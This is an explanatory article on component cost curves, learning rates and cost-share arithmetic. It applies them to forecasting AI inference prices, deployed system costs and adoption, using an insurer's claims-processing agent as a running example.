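# Component Cost Curves and Deployed System Cost in Forecasts of AI Adoption

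## Component prices, system costs and the forecasting question

A component cost curve shows how the price of one input to a technology falls over time or as producers make more of it. Engineers and economists have drawn such curves for aircraft, solar panels, batteries and computer chips, and forecasters now draw them for artificial intelligence (AI). The inputs to AI are chips and the use of trained models, and both are getting cheaper very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of benchmark performance falls 13-fold a year.

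Many writers forecast use directly from these prices. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that "lower prices lead to much more use". Epoch AI, the research group that published the 13-fold estimate, similarly concluded in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that, if the trends hold, any AI capability that exists today will soon be very cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) makes the more careful claim that price trends are key to predicting how the cost of using models will compare with the cost of human labour.

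The inference is that AI inputs get many times cheaper each year, so the cost of having AI do a piece of work falls in proportion, and organisations therefore soon use AI widely. Few people dispute that the inputs are getting cheaper, and a lower cost encourages use, though not necessarily quickly. But it is doubtful that the cost of the work falls in proportion to the price of the input, because an organisation that deploys AI pays for much besides the model.

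### What an organisation pays for

An insurer might use an AI agent to process household claims. An agent is a model that carries a job through several steps and operates other software along the way. When a customer reports a burst pipe and sends in a form, some photographs and a plumber's invoice, the agent reads the documents, looks up the policy and compares the invoice with usual prices. It then either proposes a payment or passes the claim to a member of staff. Inference means running a trained model, and suppliers usually charge for it by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. The price of a million tokens and the price of a chip are both component costs, meaning the cost of one input to a system.

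The insurer has other costs besides running the model. Programmers connect the agent to the policy records and the payment system, and fix the connection when either changes. Claims handlers check some of the agent's decisions and correct the bad ones. Somebody has to test the agent on old claims before launch, and again whenever the supplier replaces the model. Compliance staff keep the records the insurer needs if a customer or regulator asks why it refused a claim. The deployed system cost is the total cost of having AI settle claims to the standard the insurer needs, including all of this work, divided by the number of claims settled. The overhead is the deployed system cost minus the cost of running the model per settled claim.

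Whether the agent's work meets the required standard matters as much as the token bill. If the agent mishandles a claim and a handler redoes it, the insurer pays for both the tokens and the handler to settle one claim. Such failures are still common on demanding work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report from November 2026 in which staff tried six leading models on the organisation's real tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. The price per token, or even per attempt, can therefore be very low even when the cost per finished piece of work is not.

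Building the connection to the policy records is a fixed cost for the insurer, since it costs about the same for a thousand claims as for a million. Tokens and human checks are part of the marginal cost, the cost of processing one more claim. A small insurer has fewer claims than a large one over which to spread its fixed costs, so even at the same token price it may find that AI costs more than its present staff. Diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across firms, tasks and people over time, depends on many such comparisons, whose results vary from one setting to another.

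Deployed system cost falls in proportion to the token price only if overhead falls just as fast. If overhead stays constant, each further cut of the same percentage in the token price reduces the total by less.

### Wright's law

The usual tool for projecting a component's cost comes from aircraft manufacture. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs that plotted the cost of an airplane, and the parts of that cost, against the airplane's place in the production sequence. The graphs became straight lines on logarithmic scales, as Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*. Such a line means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units made so far, doubles. Forecasters call this relation Wright's law or a learning curve. Some writers use "learning curve" only for labour and materials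 within one firm and "experience curve" for total cost or a whole industry, but many use the two terms interchangeably.

Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy*, write the relation as

C(x) = C₀ (x / x₀)^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, C₀ is the cost at some starting level of production x₀, and b is a positive number that the analyst fits to past data. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The percentage fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). A value of 0.32 for b gives a learning rate of 20%.

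If a component has that 20% rate, its cost falls to 80% of the starting level after one doubling of cumulative production, 64% after two and about 11% after ten. By the tenth doubling, producers have made 1,024 times as many units as at the start. Each doubling cuts the cost by the same percentage but requires as much new production as all the production before it.

Wright's own version used the average cost of all units produced so far, rather than the cost of the newest unit. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cost guide, gives an example in which the first ten units cost $100 each on average and that average falls by 10% per doubling, so the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. The newest unit costs less than the average of all units, so an analyst who mixes the two measures gets the level of cost wrong even with the right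 rate.

Wright gave practical reasons why cost falls in this way: workers become more proficient, design changes interrupt them less often, the time spent setting up machines is spread over more units, and better tooling lets less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that Adam Smith had given almost the same reasons for the productivity of an ordinary pin factory with ten workers, but Smith traced the gain to the division of labour, which a larger scale makes possible. Since output per month and total output to date usually rise together, analysts can seldom tell from statistics alone whether a producer has learned or merely grown. McDonald and Schrattenholzer (2002), in *Learning Curves and Technology Assessment*, therefore describe the learning curve as a persistent empirical pattern, not a physical law.

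### Moore's law and the calendar

Moore's law began as a statement about chips, that the number of transistors on each doubles about every two years. Students of technology have since generalised it. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) it means an exponential fall in cost with time, for any technology:

C(t) = C₀ e^(−mt)

Here t is the number of years since the start and m is the rate of decline. To forecast cost at a given date with Wright's law, a forecaster must also estimate how much the industry will have produced by then, whereas Moore's law requires only the date.

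When cumulative production grows exponentially at a steady rate g, the two rules give the same answer, because replacing time with production in Moore's formula produces Wright's formula with b equal to m/g. If production doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls by 20% every two years, or about 11% a year, and nobody could tell from the record whether production or the passage of time caused the decline. If growth then slows so that production doubles only every four years, Moore's formula predicts that after ten years cost will be 33% of what it was when growth slowed, while Wright's predicts 57%.

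In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies by hindcasting. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year, then compared its forecast with what happened. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. They also found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so the choice of rule matters less to a forecaster than which technology is being forecast.

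Both rules leave wide margins. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how wide, and checked the result on 51 products. For a forecast τ years ahead from m past yearly changes (this m is a count of years, unrelated to the rate above), the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost under Moore's law is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

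where K² is the variance of the yearly changes. The τ stands for shocks still to come. The τ²/m arises because the forecaster has estimated the trend from a short record. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon these come to 10 and 20, so two thirds of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend. The formula for Wright's law is the same when production grows steadily. Their test, however, took future production as known. A real forecast made with Wright's law has to guess production too, and contains the error in that guess.

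Researchers can separate the effects of time and production on costs only if production did not grow smoothly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production during the Second World War, when output rose sharply and then dropped. Battlefield needs drove demand, which also dealt with a second difficulty: lower prices normally attract more buyers, so costs affect production as well as the reverse. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to accumulated experience and to a trend over time that did not depend on production, though results differed a great deal between products.

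It is still unsettled whether Moore's law or Wright's law better describes how costs fall, and the choice affects long forecasts. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give a median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, the forecast is $12 to $15, because deployment must grow more slowly as solar power matures. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

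### How much learning rates vary

Learning rates vary across technologies. The classic survey, published by Dutton and Thomas in 1984, covers 108 studies from 22 industrial sectors, including electronics, steel, papermaking and cars. Ferioli and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the rates in that survey and got a mean of about 19% and a standard deviation of about 8%, so 95% of rates should lie between 3% and 34%. The studies all concern single firms, and whole industries may not learn at the same pace.

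Learning rates within that range imply very different amounts of production. To cut its cost to a tenth, a technology with a 34% learning rate needs 47 times its starting cumulative production. At 19% it needs about 1,900 times, and at 3% far more than a million times. If an analyst applies the average rate to a new technology, the resulting forecast depends mostly on that assumption.

The learning rate for a single technology can also vary by period. McDonald and Schrattenholzer's collection of 42 energy-related rates includes two for the world market in combined-cycle gas power plants. The rate was minus 11% from 1981 to 1991, meaning that plants became more expensive as more were built, and 26% from 1991 to 1997. Both rates are based on prices, and McDonald and Schrattenholzer suggest that a few dominant suppliers may have kept prices high in the earlier period. Most learning curves for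 power technologies use prices because costs are harder to obtain, but prices also include profit, which depends on market conditions.

Samadi (2018) explains in *The experience curve theory and its application* that a learning curve can describe a part, a machine or a finished project. The more of the system a curve covers, the more kinds of cost it includes. Samadi plots global solar module prices from 1975 to 2015, which fit a learning rate of 22% closely, and the cost of whole wind power projects in the United States, which fits a rate of 6% poorly. These are different technologies, so the difference in what the curves cover accounts for only some of the contrast.

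Mishina's history of the B-17 bomber shows that direct labour fell much faster than price. Boeing's Seattle plant and its subcontractors used 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944, a fall of 89%. The government paid Boeing $242,200 for the first B-17E and $144,824 for the last B-17G, a fall of 40%. The comparison is rough, because materials made up most of the cost of an airplane and the later bombers were much improved, but a projection based on labour hours alone would have put the final price at about $26,000.

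### The dispute over overhead, and the steps of a forecast

AI forecasters face the same gap between component prices and system costs, and they disagree about whether it will last. Some expect overhead to dominate as token prices approach zero, because systems will still need connecting, checking, testing and documenting, and much of that work is done by people whose wages do not fall. They expect this to slow diffusion however cheap the models become. Others expect more capable AI to reduce overhead too, because a better model makes fewer mistakes to catch and can do much of the connecting and testing itself. Energy offers a precedent for each view. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the investment costs surrounding the solar module fell about as fast as the cost of the module, some 12% a year, while the costs surrounding the wind turbine have not fallen.

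A forecast that leaves the question open until the evidence comes in goes through these steps in order:

1. Choose the task, the standard the work must meet, and the unit in which to count it, such as one settled claim.
2. Find a price series for AI that performs at that level, and project it with a stated rule and a margin of error.
3. List everything else the organisation pays for, estimate what each item costs today, and separate the fixed costs from those that grow with the work.
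4. Give each of those items its own rate of change. That rate may be zero, and it may be as fast as the fall in model prices.
5. Add the items up for each future year to get the deployed system cost per unit of finished work.
6. Compare the result with the cost of doing the work the present way, for organisations with different volumes of it.
7. Turn the comparison into a path of adoption, allowing for the time organisations take to act on a saving, and check the early part of the path against observed use.

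## Choosing and measuring the AI price series

Once a forecaster has fixed the task and the standard, they need a price series for AI that meets that standard. Depending on the published series, AI prices have lately fallen by 7%, 40%, 13-fold or even 900-fold a year. (A 13-fold fall takes a price from $13 to $1, a drop of 92%.) The series differ mostly because they price different things: a chip, an hour of a chip's time, a token, a test score or a finished task.

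### From the chip to the token

The narrowest series divides the price of a chip by the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that this measure improves about 1.3-fold a year, so the same arithmetic costs roughly 23% less each year. But running a language model also requires memory and fast links between chips, and Epoch AI's index of inference capacity accounts for both. By that index, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity counted in operations grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who counts only operations would miss much of what newer chips add.

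Many users of AI chips rent them by the hour. The hourly price covers the server, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit as well as the chip, so it is closer to what a supplier of AI pays. But it is a poor guide to progress, because newer chips do more work in an hour, so the work can get cheaper while the hourly price stays the same. Rents also respond to scarcity. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply, and in such a market the owner of an old chip may be able to raise the rent even though the chip costs no more to run.

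Chips are also only part of the cost of a data centre. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion to build, with about two thirds going to computing equipment and one third to buildings, land and power supply. The shares of the yearly cost of ownership are different. An owner has to replace servers sooner than buildings, which raises the servers' share, but also pays for electricity and staff, which lowers it.

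The last link in the chain is the number of tokens that the equipment produces:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the equipment / millions of tokens produced per hour

Suppose a chip and its share of the data centre cost $3 an hour, and the chip produces 1,000 tokens a second across all users. That is 3.6 million tokens an hour, at $0.83 per million. If customers keep the chip busy only half the time, the cost doubles to $1.67. If engineers find a smaller model that does the same job three times as fast, the cost at full use drops to $0.28, even if hardware prices stay the same. Token prices can therefore fall much faster than chip prices.

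### The price per token

Token prices are the easiest series to collect because suppliers post them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) gathered 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used them to compare two kinds of index from January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index, which follows each model's own price from month to month, fell by 7% a year. Suppliers seldom cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and this index does not capture the improvement.

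A quality-adjusted price does register it, because it is the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, whichever product supplies it. Zhu estimated one with a hedonic regression, a standard method in economics that explains the price of a product by its characteristics:

log p = α + βθ + δₜ

Here p is a model's posted price, θ is its capability as estimated from benchmark scores, β is how strongly price rises with capability, and δₜ is the effect of month t. Since βθ accounts for capability, the monthly change in δₜ is the price change at constant capability. This index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same months, so the whole decline came from models becoming more capable.

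Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when a few cheap and capable models entered the data, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the quality-adjusted index did not fall, and the list prices of models already on sale hardly changed. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven record does not support forecasts of later months.

The estimate also depends on the benchmarks. Zhu used ten to link older and newer models, and six of them behaved differently for newer models, as they would if the questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models but did change the estimated distances between them, which the regression uses. The estimated price decline slowed from 40–59% a year, depending on the statistical treatment, to about 30%. All these figures are based on list prices. Large customers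 often negotiate discounts, and if those discounts have grown, the prices they pay have fallen faster than list prices.

Even a quality-adjusted token price leaves out how many tokens a job takes. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and suppliers charge for those steps. As *The Price of Progress* points out, such a model can cost less per token than an older one and still cost more per job.

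### The price of a fixed score

Another way to hold quality constant is to choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) applies this method to token prices on six benchmarks over about three years to early 2025. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, fell 40-fold a year.

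Such rates depend on how the analyst draws the trend. In the table Epoch AI published with the analysis, a million tokens at GPT-4's level on that exam cost $37.50 in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone imply a 26-fold fall per year, while the line fitted through all six record-low prices gives a 40-fold fall. The steepest trend in the table, close to 900-fold a year, is based on four models released within seven months of 2024, and Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines might not persist.

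A post on the forum LessWrong, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, contains a more extreme case. On the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot, three ways of fitting a line through the same points gave halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, or yearly falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold.

*The Price of Progress* also included token use, multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price to get the cost of a complete run. It then estimated how that cost changed between April 2024 and November 2025 at a constant score. Among models that offered the best score for their cost when they appeared, the cost of a run fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in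 real software, the central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it was based on 13 data points and the interval was wide enough to include a rise in cost.

The same paper separated technical progress from other causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware they need. Running these models became about 4.6 times cheaper each year. Dividing out hardware improvement left a factor of about three, which the paper attributes to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. The paper assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but its source, an Epoch AI estimate, gives a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar. That is a somewhat smaller fall in cost and would leave a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms. The correction is small compared with the interval on GPQA Diamond,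 which runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

Roodman and Bye also priced whole answers rather than tokens, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price had fallen an average of 13-fold a year since 2023 (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*), with declines ranging from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

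| Source | Period | What it prices | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token from the same model | 7% fall |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token at constant capability | 40% fall (10% to 59%) |
| Adamczewski | About three years to early 2025 | A token from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold fall |
| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold fall |
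| Roodman and Bye | Since 2023 | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold fall |
| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run with the best model of the day | 3- to 18-fold rise |

### Why the estimates differ

Reasoning models account for part of the gap between Adamczewski's figures and the later ones. If the cheapest model to reach a score in 2025 uses ten times as many tokens as its predecessor, its token price overstates the saving by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the 2025 estimate did not allow for this, and puts the fall at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year.

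The age of a capability matters at least as much. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given performance level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* found a similar contrast between difficult and easy levels. The price of runs in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, and the price of runs in the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. A study of mostly new achievements will therefore report a faster decline than a study of old ones, even if both measure correctly. For a capability that is already two years old, the 13-fold average implies a further 169-fold fall over the next two years, whereas a steady 4.7-fold rate implies 22-fold.

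Zhu's index falls more slowly than the fixed-score series partly because it averages over every model on sale, including many that a cost-conscious buyer would avoid. Even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed capability, however, the token price fell by just 37% to 57% a year. But for 56 models with usage records from 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year, and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted each model by its use. That sample is small and comes from one marketplace. Zhu's data on cost per task cover only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate and cannot test it, so the two series remain unreconciled.

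Benchmarks may exaggerate the decline in price. Many cheap models are distilled, meaning that developers train a small model to imitate the output of a large one. Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. An organisation that switches to the cheapest model with the right score may therefore not get work of the same quality.

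### Tokens per task and cost per task

An organisation pays for tasks, and its cost per task is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens used. Suppose an insurer's agent uses 20,000 tokens on a claim at $10 per million tokens, so the claim costs 20 cents. The price later falls tenfold to $1 per million, but the newer model uses 100,000 tokens per claim because it reasons at greater length, opens more documents and checks its arithmetic. The claim now costs 10 cents, whereas a forecaster who had followed only the token price would have expected 2 cents.

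Token use can also fall enough to lower the cost of a result while the token price rises. To answer about 27% of the questions on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Epoch AI reports that the cost fell only about threefold, because each token from GPT-5.2 cost almost three times as much.

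The few series that track the cost of completed tasks disagree, so they don't settle the matter. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates the expected spending per correct answer, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. For complex quantitative problems, the lowest such cost roughly halved every few months. The paper also found that asking a model repeatedly and taking the majority answer seldom improved results enough to justify the expense. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), by the software consultancy CatalystNeuro, analyzes data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It puts the cost per task at a given capability at about a thirtieth of its level a year earlier. Zhu, using token counts from the same firm, could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in cost per task. This result is weak evidence either way, because the firm had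 counted tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month.

None of these tasks includes the labour of checking the output or redoing failures, which counts as overhead. The tasks are also much shorter than most jobs. The only reliable series for an organisation's own work may be one it records itself.

### The newest models and the total bill

The best available performance is getting more expensive even as existing capabilities get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. For example, if a given amount of inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain in performance takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record run costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one of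 its models on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of the run was held constant, so much of the apparent progress accompanied higher spending.

Frontier costs can rise without the same work becoming more expensive. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for the rise. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also have taken a person longer, and they may use more computing relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with labour. If a model costs $20 to run on a job that would take an engineer an eight-hour day, and last year's model cost $1 to run on a half-hour job, the cost per job has risen 20-fold, but the cost per hour of human work replaced has risen only from $2 to $2.50.

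The frontier price series is still the right one for some organisations. Some firms have tasks that only the newest models can do, so they pay the frontier price. Firms that always upgrade to the best model may see their cost per task rise every year. A firm that needs a fixed standard of performance can wait for cheaper models to reach it.

An organisation's total bill is the cost per task times the number of tasks, and falling prices encourage people to run more tasks. If the insurer in the example above has the agent handle 10,000 claims at 20 cents each, it spends $2,000. At 10 cents, it may also find it worthwhile to have the agent screen every small claim, recheck old ones and draft letters. If that brings the total to 40,000 tasks, it spends $4,000, twice as much as before at half the price per task. CatalystNeuro expects this pattern generally and compares it with the Jevons paradox,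 the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase total consumption.

Aggregate figures are consistent with that expectation but do not prove it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money went into training new models, so the increase overstates the growth in use by customers. Total spending can also rise while unit prices fall, so neither trend can be inferred from the other.

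### Price and cost

All the series from the token upwards measure suppliers' prices, which can move differently from the cost of supply, partly because profit margins change. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a performance level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up, and that this may explain why prices fall fastest at the start. Competitors do catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card in 2025 were a year or less behind the frontier.

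*The Price of Progress* gives a rough idea of how much shrinking margins contribute to falling prices. On GPQA Diamond, runs became 5.3 times cheaper a year across all models and 4.6 times cheaper among open-weight models alone. On competition mathematics, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7. If open-weight prices track cost, most of the fall on GPQA Diamond came from technical progress, while a large part of the fall on mathematics had another cause, probably competition between providers. Margins can fall only so far, so a forecaster who extends the full rate for many years is assuming that they never reach their limit.

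Subsidies can have a similar effect. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so prices may have fallen partly because companies charge less than their costs. Outsiders can't easily check how much of the decline this explains. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026 and for the first time surpass their combined cash flow from operations. Lenders and investors who fill the gap will want a return, which could push prices up, although overbuilding could just as easily push them down.

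Shortages have the opposite effect to subsidies. When chips are scarce, suppliers can keep prices up while their own costs fall, and prices may then drop abruptly once new data centres open. The price a customer will pay is what matters for a decision in the coming year, but the trend in cost is a safer guide for a projection over five or ten years. Open-weight models provide the best public evidence of that trend.

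### A rule for choosing

A forecaster should hold quality fixed, count all the tokens, and match the benchmark to the task. Quality should be fixed because the list price of a single model understates progress, while the price of the newest model reflects both progress and the pursuit of higher quality. The price per token is not enough because it omits how many tokens a model uses, including those for reasoning. The benchmark matters because measured rates of progress within one study range from 7-fold a year on games to 19-fold on mathematics.

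No public benchmark closely matches claims handling. The insurer could keep a few hundred settled claims as a test set and, every quarter, record the total token bill of the cheapest model that handles them to the insurer's standard. Until it has a few years of records, it has to use a rate from a published series for a capability of similar difficulty and age, and it should run the forecast with both a slow and a fast rate. If tokens per claim stay constant, a claim that now costs 20 cents to handle would cost about 4 cents after three years if prices fell at Zhu's rate of 40% a year, and about a hundredth of a cent if they fell 13-fold a year.

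## How a falling component changes the total: the arithmetic of cost shares

Suppose the insurer's model cost per claim falls from 20 cents to 4 cents. If settling a claim originally costs 25 cents in all, the saving of 16 cents cuts the total by 64%. If it originally costs $10, the same saving cuts the total by 1.6%. The effect of a cheaper component depends on its cost share, the fraction of total system cost it accounts for at a given time.

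### From cost share to pass-through

The cost T of one finished unit of work is the sum of the costs of its components:

T = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If a component that costs c₁ gets cheaper by a fraction f and the other components' costs stay the same, the total cost T falls by f × c₁. As a fraction of the total, that is f × s, where s = c₁/T is the component's cost share. So if a component with a 20% share gets 1% cheaper, the total falls by 0.2%. Pass-through is the percentage fall in system cost that results from a 1% fall in a component's cost, and it equals the cost share as long as nothing else changes.

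The share itself shrinks as the component gets cheaper. When the component costs a fraction r of what it cost at the start, the total is 1 − s + sr of its starting level, and the component's share of that smaller total is

sr / (1 − s + sr)

A tenfold fall (r = 0.1) in the cost of a component with a 20% share (s = 0.2) lowers the total to 82% of its starting level and the component's share to 2.4%. The next 1% fall in the component's cost then lowers the total by 0.024%. If the component were free, the total would still be 1 − s, here 80% of its starting level, which is the cost floor.

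When the costs of several components change at once, the total changes at the average of their rates, weighted by cost share. The fastest-falling component makes up a smaller share of the total each year, so the total's rate of decline moves towards that of the slowest-falling component.

The table below applies this arithmetic to a task that initially costs an organisation $100, including overhead. In every row, the cost of running the model per finished task falls tenfold a year.

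| Model's share at the start | Overhead | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Constant | $100 | $82.00 | $80.20 | $80.02 |
| 80% | Constant | $100 | $28.00 | $20.80 | $20.08 |
| 20% | Falls 15% a year | $100 | $70.00 | $58.00 | $49.15 |

With an 80% share, the cost of the task falls 72% in the first year. A forecaster who projected the same percentage fall into the second year would expect the task to cost less than $8, when it would cost $20.80. *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, warns of this mistake in solar power. It says that modules now make up a much smaller share of the cost of a solar installation than they did a few years earlier, so anyone who applies the module's rate of decline to the whole installation will very probably mispredict its diffusion.

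In the last row, the model accounts for 2 cents of the $49.15 by the third year, and nearly all the later savings come from overhead. If the model's cost fell only threefold a year, the task would cost $49.87 by then. For an organisation in this position, choosing between a fast and a slow AI price series matters far less than how fast its overhead falls.

### The component-learning model

The same arithmetic applies to learning curves. Ferioli and colleagues proposed a model with two parts, one that learns and one whose cost stays constant:

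C(x) = aC₀ (x/x₀)^(−b) + (1 − a)C₀

Here a is the learning part's share of the initial cost, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in Wright's law. In the main example a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, so the learning part makes up 60% of the initial cost and has a learning rate of 19%. After cumulative production grows a thousandfold, the learning part costs about 13% of what it did at the start. The total is then 0.6 × 0.126 + 0.4, or about 48% of its starting level, and it can't fall below 40% however much production grows. The first doubling of production lowers the total by 11%, but a further doubling after the thousandfold growth lowers it by only 3%.

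Other components usually get cheaper too, at their own rates. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The bipolar plates had a learning rate of 18%, and their share of the cost of a cell fell from 51% to 24% as production grew a thousandfold. If the rest of the cell had stayed at the same cost, the share would have fallen to about 13%, so the other parts must have become cheaper as well, though more slowly.

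The fuller version of the model also gives each component its own starting level of cumulative production, which can matter as much as its learning rate. Suppose two components both have a 20% learning rate, but manufacturers have made one unit of the first and 1,000 units of the second. If they make another 1,000 units of each, the first goes through about ten doublings and its cost falls to 11% of its starting value, while the second goes through one doubling and its cost falls to 80%. Ferioli and colleagues give the example of wind turbines, which use so little steel compared with all the steel ever made that building more of them does little to make steel cheaper.

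It can also be unclear whose production counts towards learning. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) point out in *The structure of technological learning* that the equipment around an electrolyser's core, together with engineering and construction, accounts for most of a project's investment cost. These costs fall with worldwide deployment if builders everywhere learn from one another, but only with each region's own deployment if the skills stay local. AI deployment raises a similar question. When a supplier finds a cheaper way to run a model, every customer of that model benefits, but an insurer's experience of connecting the model to its own records may not help anyone else.

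Learning can make one component cheaper without visibly reducing the total cost. Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Component-learning for energy technologies*, found that builders of hydrogen plants had learned to build them more cheaply, but found no observable fall in the cost of the whole production process. Ouassou and colleagues explain that most of the cost of producing hydrogen is the natural gas, coal or electricity used.

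### Why past data can hide a floor

Ferioli and colleagues found that a cost floor often does not show up as a bend in the learning curve. They generated data from their own formula with the values above and fitted a straight learning curve on logarithmic scales. Over three orders of magnitude of production, the line had an R² of 0.95, where R² is the share of the variation in the data that a line accounts for. The average for published energy learning curves is about 0.81, so a technology with a floor at 40% of its initial cost could appear to follow a straight learning curve unusually closely.

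The fitted line has a learning rate of 7%, between the 19% of the learning part and the zero of the constant part. Applying the 7% rate to another thousandfold growth in production, starting from the 48% level, lowers the total to about 23% of the original cost, whereas the formula that generated the data gives 41%. Ferioli and colleagues report that straight lines fit well for many other combinations of share and learning rate, and that R² drops below 0.9 mainly when the learning part is less than about a tenth of the cost or has a very high learning rate.

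Earlier analysts had fitted real gas turbine prices in two ways. A single straight line gave a learning rate of 13%, with an R² of 0.95. Two straight lines gave 19% for the earlier data (R² of 0.97) and 10% for the later data (R² of 0.94), but a change in the learning rate undermines the method, which assumes a constant one. The two-part formula gave an R² of 0.97 on the same prices, with 80% of the initial cost falling at a learning rate of 24% and the rest staying constant.

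The single line and the two-part curve barely differ within the data but diverge beyond it. With those parameters, both put the price at about 25% of its starting level after production grows a thousandfold. After production grows another thousandfold, the line puts it at 6% of the starting level and the two-part curve at 20%.

The gas-turbine result shows that a floor is possible, but it is weak evidence that one exists. The two-part formula has an extra parameter, which helps it fit, and Ferioli and colleagues chose the 80% share because it fitted best, without examining what turbines are made of. They accept that the data cannot rule out any of the three curves. Even a visible bend in the curve would not prove that a floor exists, because some researchers attribute slower learning to saturated markets. *A review of methods to analyze technological change in industry* (Toribio-Ramirez,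 van der Zwaan and colleagues, 2025) describes this explanation as part of a long dispute over whether learning rates stay constant as technologies mature.

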